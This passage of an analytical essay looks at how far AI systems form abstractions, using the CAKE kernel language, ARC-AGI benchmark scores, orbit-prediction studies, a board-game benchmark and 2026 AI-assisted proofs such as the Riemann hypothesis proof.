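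CAKE is more impressive in the range of programs it can express. Its tests cover about 28 families of kernels, including attention, matrix multiplication and several newer designs. In eleven comparisons with leading expert kernels, ten of the CAKE versions were at least as fast, and the other reached 96.5% of the expert kernel's speed. One CAKE version of FlashAttention-4 takes 430 lines, compared with 2,369 for the core of the original, although line counts in different languages are only roughly comparable. So CAKE meets both of P1's requirements fairly well on Nvidia's chips.

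It is harder to say how much credit the agents deserve. They found common patterns in a large body of code and made a small vocabulary from them, which is abstraction in the sense used here. But they drew the patterns from kernels in which human experts had already solved the hard problems. People also steered the language towards the Blackwell design, told the agents what the checks should do, and approved changes to the compiler. Ye and colleagues did not test what agents would have produced without this help, or whether the language carries over to other companies' chips.

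It is also too early to say whether people will build on CAKE as they have on Triton. Its kernels are more likely to spread than the language. The team offered four of them to FlashInfer, an existing library, and at least one is written in plain CUDA, so people can use it without CAKE.

So the gap that P1 described in 2024 has narrowed considerably, but these cases don't close it. Agents did a large share of the design work on CAKE, but they have not yet shown that, without an expert's direction, they can choose an abstraction that other programmers adopt.

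### Whether agents need a shared abstraction

The gap could also stop mattering. People want an abstraction partly because writing each kernel by hand takes so long, and agents can write the kernels instead. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes an agent that wrote FlashAttention for two generations of Nvidia chips without any of the usual libraries. The Blackwell version is 10,200 lines long, which few people would want to maintain. It handles many cases by sending each to a different kernel, a structure the agent adopted after its attempt at a single kernel stalled. Some of the decisive gains, such as removing a copy that took 38 microseconds per call, came from outside the kernels, where a tool that worked only on kernel code would have missed them.

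*Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) describes a disagreement among compiler developers about how far this can go. The developers of TVM, a compiler for machine learning, argue that agents still need a common representation of programs, because it lets them share tools for checking code and saves each one from inventing its own. The company Together reached a different conclusion when it built a compiler around agents. Agents that worked directly on the source code spent about 20% of their time reading it, but they found optimisations that the company's intermediate representation could not express. Expert-written strategies did worse than a simple instruction to make the program as fast as possible.

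These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an abstraction can help check a program even if it is too restrictive for writing one. The k-means test suggests that agents benefit from such checks. Barber, who works at Meta, expects the answer to keep changing as agents improve. If agents eventually need abstractions mainly to check programs, P1's question becomes easier, because the design no longer has to be convenient for a human programmer.

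Changes to a shared language can still affect users whom its designers never meet. Triton's compiler used to merge a multiplication and a following addition into one instruction, which skips a rounding step and can slightly change the result. OpenAI wanted the compiler to behave more predictably, so it removed this feature and explicitly added the merged instruction to its own kernels that relied on it. It used its coding agent, Codex, for large-scale changes of this kind. Other organisations' kernels also relied on the old behaviour, and OpenAI had not changed those. At a Triton conference, an OpenAI engineer mentioned that the change was already in the public version, and Barber recalls a few people in the audience hurriedly searching through code.

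## Puzzles and games with unstated rules

Some tests try to measure how well a person or model forms abstractions without the kind of expert material that CAKE's agents started from. The solver sees a few examples, or an unfamiliar game, and has to find the rule. Specialist knowledge helps little, and the solver needs only basic ideas such as "object", "inside" and "above".

### From grid puzzles to games

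The best-known tests of this kind are in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must work out that rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) shows a puzzle from ConceptARC, a simpler set in the same format. Each input grid contains several coloured shapes, two of which are missing from the output. The solver must first see the coloured cells as separate objects and compare the two grids to find which objects are missing. They might be the smallest, the ones of a certain colour, or the highest and lowest. The solver then checks each idea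 against the other pairs. "Remove the smallest" fails on one pair, but "remove the top and bottom objects" works on all of them, so the solver applies that rule to the new grid. The rule is an abstraction because it uses the objects' vertical order and ignores their size, colour and number.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the format in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The player has to try things, work out how the game responds, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55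 that the organisers use to test models, and 55 for a competition.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical first-time human player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for the level is

the smaller of 1.15 and (*h*/*a*)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human therefore gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, and thinking does not lower the score.

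### Scores since 2019

| Version | People | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 64% on average, on a somewhat easier set | About 20% (competition winner, 2020) | 88% (preview of OpenAI's o3, 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The organisers checked with over 400 people that every puzzle was solvable | 24% (competition winner, 2025) | 52.9% (GPT-5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | At least two testers finished every game | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup (GPT-6 Astra) |

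The competition scores come from *ARC-AGI-3*, and the human average and o3's score come from Beger and colleagues. The GPT-5.2 score comes from a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. R&D World reports Opus 4.6's score, the highest when ARC-AGI-3 launched. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, but by the end of July The Decoder was reporting 30.2% for Claude Opus 5.

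At the launch, the foundation contrasted AI scores below 1% with games that were 100% solvable by humans, which doesn't mean a typical person would score 100%. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. On the forum LessWrong, momom2 called the launch comparison "basically p-hacking", because the metric sets human performance at 100% by definition. The criticism of the human figure is fair, but the gap was still large. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

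### Ability and setup

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the official test's scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

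OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now reports results for both kinds of setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores from September on the 55 games that the organisers use for testing:

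| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI's memory settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With OpenAI's settings, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. The "none" setting should produce little earlier reasoning to retain, so most of its 61-point gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

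The model also matters, since OpenAI's best score in the foundation's generic setup rose from 0.43% with GPT-5.5 to 62.7% with Astra in a few months, and memory settings can't explain that increase. The column with the higher scores is the better guide to what an agent could do in research, because a laboratory would leave the memory settings on, while the lower scores show how much Astra depends on them. SlopCodeBench similarly handicapped its agents by showing them their old code without the reasons behind it.

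A hand-built scaffold can do more than help a model remember, because it can contain its builders' understanding of a game. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% overall, reached 97.1% on one known game with such a scaffold. OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, contain nothing about any game. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different companies' models could make comparisons less fair, but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

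Astra's notes are more direct evidence that it forms abstractions. It invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. In a setup that let it run code, it wrote a small library for a maze game, starting with navigation and then adding rules for combat and moving patrols. One of its programs compared its predictions with what happened. With OpenAI's memory settings and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient.

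### Intended rules and shortcuts

A correct answer doesn't show which rule the solver used. One ConceptARC puzzle shows a row of coloured cells, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Models usually receive the grid as text, with a number for each colour. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often and take the second smallest of them, or the only one if there is just one. This happened to give the correct answer in the actual puzzle. In a hypothetical row 2, 5, 8, both rules give 5, but if the row is 5, 2, 8, the right answer is 2 and Claude's rule still gives 5.

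Beger and colleagues asked three models to state their rule for each of 480 ConceptARC puzzles. They compared these rules with the ones the puzzles' designers had intended and with rules that people had written in an earlier study. With text input and a code tool, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, while people solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people.

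The comparison with people is less clear than these two percentages suggest, because the team could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. o3 gave a correct answer with the intended rule on about 55% of all 480 tasks. For people the figure is between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclassified rules were right. People also saw the tasks as pictures, without the colour numbers that some of the models' shortcuts relied on. The models' answers matched their stated rules in over 90% of the cases the team checked, which is some evidence that the models used those rules.

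With pictures, however, accuracy understated how often o3 found the intended rule. Its answers were correct for 29.2% of the tasks, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often found the rule but then produced the wrong grid, sometimes because it got the grid's size wrong.

The models in that study date from 2025, by which time models had already improved a great deal. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) had found GPT-4, the model P1 was judging, far behind people on the same puzzles. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues created a newer test in *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), generating 1,600 puzzles with ten test grids each so that a shortcut would be more likely to fail on at least one grid. The best open-weight model they tested got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

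A model that always either found the rule or missed it completely would solve all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles, while one whose errors were spread at random would do so in about 1% (0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.011). The result lies between the two, so the models must often have had a rule that worked for only some grids, or made mistakes in applying the right one. Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represent puzzles internally. They found that the models grouped puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, even when the puzzles involved different concepts. The models had formed abstractions, but mostly not the ones the puzzles' designers intended.

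### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also make excellent predictions without the abstraction a scientist would want. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the positions of planets, which it did almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them.

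The predicted forces were inaccurate. When the team used a program to search for a formula that fit the predictions, the program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the team gave a simple method the true positions, velocities and masses, the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time. In a smaller test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also predicted forces badly from ten known values per solar system, but the team hadn't told them that the numbers were forces.

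Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the model's setup. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model started with no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. The model then learned the shape of each planet's ellipse, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had, but still didn't represent the forces precisely.

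It did so only when they let it see no more than the last two positions. For short time steps, Newton's law makes those two sufficient:

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) − *GM* Δ*t*² *r*(*t*)/|*r*(*t*)|³

Here *r*(*t*) is the planet's position relative to the sun, *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* the sun's mass. The last term is the effect of gravity. A model given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to the whole path, so it has to compute something like this term. Liu and colleagues could read the force from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.999, compared with 0.9 for a model given 100 positions.

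The model that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately, so it had the better abstraction for the task it was trained on. Newton's law is more useful because it also applies to problems other than orbits, but the training did not reward that. Liu and colleagues' fix also depended on their knowledge of Newton's law, which led them to choose two positions and to look for the force they found inside the model. A researcher studying an unknown system would not have such knowledge.

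### Learning a board game with a notebook

Research also requires drawing general lessons from repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested this with *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known card-based game about exploring a wilderness. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the rulebook and a notebook for lessons, and were told that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count. None showed improvement over 30 playthroughs, and all stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21.

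The agents experimented little, although their choice of cards before each playthrough could double the highest possible score. They also kept pursuing objectives without first dealing with threats, a basic mistake that uses up the deck. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round this way, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. A guide with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 points, so finding the lessons was not the agents' only difficulty. A later, more detailed guide helped more.

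An outside audit described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often recorded anecdotes instead of strategies. The auditors thought the setup made learning harder than necessary and suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the skill it is testing.

Newer models do learn. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored five points higher in one setting with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three points. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting an overpowered card that the best human player had also used. Epoch AI has since banned the card. The ban makes sense for a test of general skill at the game, but in research, finding a component that makes most of a problem unnecessary would be valuable.

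### What the tests show about research

A low score on these tests is weak evidence that a model can't do research. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 after solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture. Besides the memory problem, the input format may have lowered its score. People see the games as pictures, but the model received each 64 × 64 grid as text. Text might make objects harder to see, but it helped the models on ConceptARC, so the format could have raised or lowered the score.

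Cost limits can also lower scores. To save money, the foundation planned to stop agents at five times the human action count. An agent that slow would earn only 4% for the level anyway, but the limit may keep a slow learner from reaching the later levels, which are worth the most. Even with such savings, Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The difference may matter little to a laboratory whose experiments cost far more.

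A model may score well because it trained on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, matched numbers to colours the way ARC does, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models have trained on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, whether or not their developers intended this. Answers are easy to check automatically, so a developer could generate millions of puzzles and train on the solutions. To make this harder, the foundation tried to make each ARC-AGI-3 game different from the others and from existing video games. But developers have had 25 public games to imitate since March, and the foundation does not say whether OpenAI trained Astra on anything similar.

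If Astra's results do reflect a general ability, they matter most for the analysis stage of research. A researcher who wants to know why a training run keeps failing has to find a hidden cause with as few experiments as possible, much as a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to find the rules in few moves. The games are easier than research because the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a definite goal. ARC Prize itself says they do not capture the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents completed all the engineering for two projects but made little progress on the research questions, though they used models older than Astra.

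The resemblance is weaker for the kind of abstraction P1 had in mind. A puzzle's designer has already chosen the rule, and the solver can test each guess against the examples. Someone designing a language for GPU code has no such rule to find, and can't test a design against the programs people will later write in it. A mathematician who introduces a new concept faces a similar problem, because only later work can show how useful the definition is.

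## Mathematical proofs and new concepts

In 2026, AI systems helped prove several of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. These proofs are the strongest evidence so far that language models now reason deeply, because a long proof has to remain valid over a very large number of steps and the models had no published solution to copy. The evidence is better for reasoning with abstractions than for creating them, and mathematicians disagree about whether the models have created any. A computer can check a fully written-out proof within hours, but mathematicians may need decades to find out whether a definition was worth introducing.

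### How models learned to reason in steps

P1's complaint that GPT-4's reasoning was shallow fits the way a language model computes. To produce one token, the model sends the text through its layers once, in order. A model with 64 layers therefore has 64 sequential steps per token, however hard the question is. Each layer does a huge amount of arithmetic in parallel, but that doesn't help when each step of the reasoning needs the result of the one before it.

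Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps two of them at a time, a thousand times. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fixed number of layers is enough for a model to work out the final order in a single pass for every number of swaps. If the model can write down the order after each swap, the task becomes easy, because it only has to apply one swap to the order it has just written.

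Merrill and Sabharwal proved a general result of this kind in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). In a single pass, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can solve only problems that suit shallow parallel computation. A few written steps add little. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, the transformer can track any system with a fixed number of states, such as the cups. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual definition of solving a problem efficiently.

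The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. GPT-4 could already write out steps when a user asked for them. Developers later changed how they trained models. They let a model write long chains of steps, checked the final answers, and reinforced the chains that led to correct ones.

DeepSeek described a method for this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and in the simplest case an attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The method then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

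advantage = (reward − the group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

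| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success counts for more than a common one. But if all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would learn from only about 0.8% of its groups of eight attempts.

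The method also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the model introduces a helpful abstraction and then makes an arithmetic error, training discourages both. Over many attempts, training should still reinforce abstractions that often lead to correct answers. DeepSeek used this kind of training, without first fine-tuning the model on worked solutions, to raise the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

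In mathematics, a program that checks proofs can supply rewards for training a model, even when a problem has no numerical answer. Google DeepMind used such a program to train AlphaProof, which it announced in 2024. A company choosing an attention mechanism for its next model has no comparable source of rewards. It makes the choice once, may wait months for the result, and doesn't have several finished models to compare.

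Scores on hard mathematics problems have risen quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier. However, every problem in the benchmark already had a known answer, whereas nobody knows what a proof of an open conjecture will look like, or whether one exists.

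### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians can extend this function to complex numbers, and the hypothesis is that all its zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on the line where the real part of *s* is ½. The zeros determine how far the number of primes up to *X* can differ from a smooth estimate. If they all lie on the line, the error is never much larger than √*X*. When *X* is a trillion, there are about 38 billion primes, and the error would be at most on the scale of a million.

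On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

Volunteers confirmed the result within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the statement in Mathlib, and several independently written programs checked the logic. Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false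 proof, which guards against a flaw in Lean itself.

The checks do not show who had the ideas, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account of this. The argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, which can prove an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. The method bounds the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a function that is zero at every solution, *M* times over. A function of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so the equation has at most *D*/*M* solutions. If *D* is 1,000 and *M* is 10, there are at most 100.

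A derivative can reveal whether a polynomial's zero is repeated, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so Stepanov's method had no obvious counterpart for the original hypothesis. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and looked for the right analogous situation. This led Alpöge and Claude to theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift could imitate one repetition of a zero, and Claude suggested using a chain of √*X* lifts to study the primes up to *X*. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

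Alpöge supplied the problem, the plan and the analogy, while Claude supplied at least one decisive step and much of the technical work. This division is approximate because it comes from one participant's memory of an intense few weeks. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. It begins with a result on Stepanov's method that OpenAI had released, so the proof also drew on mathematics from another company's AI.

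The claimed proof also drew on a great deal of human mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects mathematicians' first reactions. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Terence Tao saw much of the Langlands programme in it, a network of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory with symmetric functions.

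An earlier result is easier to attribute. Claude (2026), a paper that names the model as its author, proves that at least two-thirds of the zeros lie on Riemann's line, in the limit of large numbers. In 2020, Pratt, Robles and colleagues proved this for slightly more than five-twelfths. According to the paper, Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, but the argument is Claude's. Alpöge and Ralph Furman independently derived it again. The paper's listed key terms include pair correlation, a standard way of studying the zeros, and Sylvester's law of inertia, a nineteenth-century theorem in linear algebra. Both ideas are old, so the novelty probably lies in how the argument combines them.

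### Yang–Mills theory, class groups and spanning trees

Yang–Mills theories describe forces between particles. According to 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), Yang and Mills wrote down the first in 1954. Physicists have used the quantum version for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. In October 2026 OpenAI produced a formal proof that it does. The proof covers half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The other half, the existence of a "mass gap", was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

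OpenAI took the proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that the hard question was whether the formal proof proved the theorem that OpenAI had announced, rather than whether it was valid, "which a computer settles". At first, the formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

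Deciding which properties a theory must have to count as Yang–Mills theory requires abstraction, and people had to correct the first version. A proof checker could not have caught the mistake, because the weaker theorem was true. The committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work the construction relies on, which makes it harder to tell how much of the mathematics was new.

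The next result concerns numbers that have more than one factorisation. Among whole numbers, each number has only one factorisation into primes. Among numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, 6 has two:

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5)

None of these four factors splits any further. Mathematicians measure how badly unique factorisation fails in such a system with a finite object called its class group. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of these groups. One of their predictions is that, across all the systems that use the square root of a negative number, a class group has on average exactly 2 elements whose fifth power is the identity (the element that acts like 1 in multiplication). The number of these elements is always 1, 5, 25 or a higher power of 5, so if only 1 and 5 ever occurred, a quarter of the systems would have 5.

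Google DeepMind proved this case in December 2026. The Chinese outlet 新智元 gives the history in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). Davenport and Heilbronn proved the corresponding statement for 3 in 1971, and Manjul Bhargava later found a more elegant explanation that uses cubes of numbers. For 5, nobody could even show that the average was finite. The best bound, from 2000, allowed the total for systems up to size *X* to grow slightly faster than *X*^(5/4), while the conjectured growth is like *X*. When *X* is a trillion, the two differ by a factor of about a thousand.

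Two groups of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 worked on the proof with one human collaborator, Carlo Pagano of Concordia University. The main paper is 191 pages, and the agents also translated its main theorem into Lean. 新智元 describes their approach as splitting the problem into a "double cube". If that is accurate, the agents probably extended Bhargava's idea rather than starting from an unrelated one. Extending it was still hard, since human experts had not managed it in decades.

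The last result is the closest to AI research, because it is an algorithm. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had long wanted a deterministic algorithm for finding one, meaning an algorithm that makes no random choices, whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle came extremely close. His algorithm's running time has an extra factor, but that factor stays below 5 for any network anyone could build, so the remaining gap mattered almost only to theorists.

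Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song closed it in November 2026 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument. The AI seems to have needed much less guidance than Claude did on the Riemann hypothesis, and the three understood its argument well enough to improve the explanation.

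In all these cases, people posed the problem. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says the same of November's results in general, and adds that human researchers supplied the initial strategies. The claim about strategies does not seem to hold for the spanning-tree algorithm, and it does not fit most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October. Most of those came from a single prompt each, according to a *Quanta* article that Torres summarises.

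### Whether AI creates mathematical concepts

The two factorisations of 6 show what a new concept can do. In the 1840s Ernst Kummer proposed that the factors were not the most basic ones, and that "ideal numbers" lay behind them. In 1871 Richard Dedekind gave the idea its modern form by defining an ideal as a certain kind of set of numbers. With three prime ideals, which one can call *P*, *Q* and *R*, the factorisations become

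2 × 3 = (*P* × *P*) × (*Q* × *R*)

(1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5) = (*P* × *Q*) × (*P* × *R*)

Both contain the same ideals, so factorisation is unique again. The definition is an abstraction in the sense used here because it ignores everything about a set of numbers except how it multiplies. It was also useful far beyond this problem. The modern definition of the class group depends on it, so DeepMind's theorem would be hard even to state without it.

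None of the AI results has yet produced a concept of this importance. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians know so far, the Riemann proof did not require a new kind of mathematics. Zador compares it to IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching further than a person could. The atlas maps how several proofs, some by people and some by AI, draw on different fields. One of its measures, the effective number of fields, is 1 if all the steps belong to one field and *N* if they are spread evenly over *N* fields.

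That measure can show how widely a proof ranges, but not whether it contains a new concept. It assigns every step to an existing field, so it would have classified Dedekind's ideals as number theory or algebra. The comparison with Deep Blue also has a weakness, because a chess program can list the legal moves in any position, whereas a proof can introduce any definition at any step. A blind search for a proof would almost never succeed. Claude must have had some way of judging which ideas were promising, and the chain of √*X* lifts seems to have come from an analogy.

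According to Zador, Tao said in March 2026 that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. On present evidence, the proof makes such a connection. But Tao was wrong about the date. As late as October, he thought the problem was beyond current AI and that people and AI together might make further progress on it around 2050.

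Other mathematicians care more about whether anyone understands the result. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading expert on Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Written versions of the argument run to over 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede say the achievement is therefore empty. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight, and by that definition nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis yet.

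This is partly a dispute about the word "proof". The theorem is true whether or not anyone understands it, and the many published results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" no longer need the condition. But De Toffoli and Duede have a point about concepts. A concept is useful because it lets people or machines do more with less effort, and a proof that nobody can summarise has not yet given them such a concept. Alpöge expects the argument to become much shorter, and Torres reports that Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years.

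The proof may also contain important new definitions that nobody has noticed, because it is long and no person has read all of the code. If other proofs became shorter by importing definitions from it, that would be good evidence that Claude had created useful abstractions. In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao called part of this work "canonicalization", which McBurnett quotes him as defining as the stage when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Dedekind did something similar for Kummer's idea about 25 years later.

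The mathematician Kit Yates is more enthusiastic. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) calls the proof a possible "Move 37" moment for mathematics, referring to a move that Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played in 2016. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, and Go players have since learned from the program's style. The comparison implies that mathematicians will learn from the AI's proof, but they have hardly begun to do so.

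OpenAI's October release of 722 papers gives a broader sample, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the first days of reading through them. Chaim Goodman-Strauss found new mathematical ideas in a paper about a three-dimensional tile whose copies never form a repeating pattern, although the paper was "unnecessarily difficult to read". Jeremy Avigad wrote that the release clearly included major advances. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, found several papers in that field too vague to count as proofs, and OpenAI withdrew three papers on algebraic geometry because of a misplaced minus sign. Daniel Litt suggested treating the whole collection as something like "raw data". These criticisms do not apply equally to papers with formal proofs, which a computer has checked, but only about 42% of the papers had one at that point.

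These cases make it hard to argue that models only recombine what they have read. Goodman-Strauss found new ideas in a paper by AI, and the experts who worked on the spanning-tree algorithm credit AI with its main ideas. But there is no example of other mathematicians adopting a definition by AI for their own work. The most important results are only weeks or months old, so the lack of an example is weak evidence that AI cannot produce such a definition.

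### AI research without a proof checker

Mowshowitz quotes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Forecasters had not expected the proof until 2035, which also shows that it is unsafe to assume a present weakness of AI will last.

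The argument is convincing for some parts of the work. FlashAttention's running totals, for example, depend on an algebraic identity. A model could discover and prove such an identity, and timing the resulting kernel would show whether it was faster. The spanning-tree result shows that models can already find algorithms that specialists had failed to find for decades, at least when both correctness and running time can be proved.

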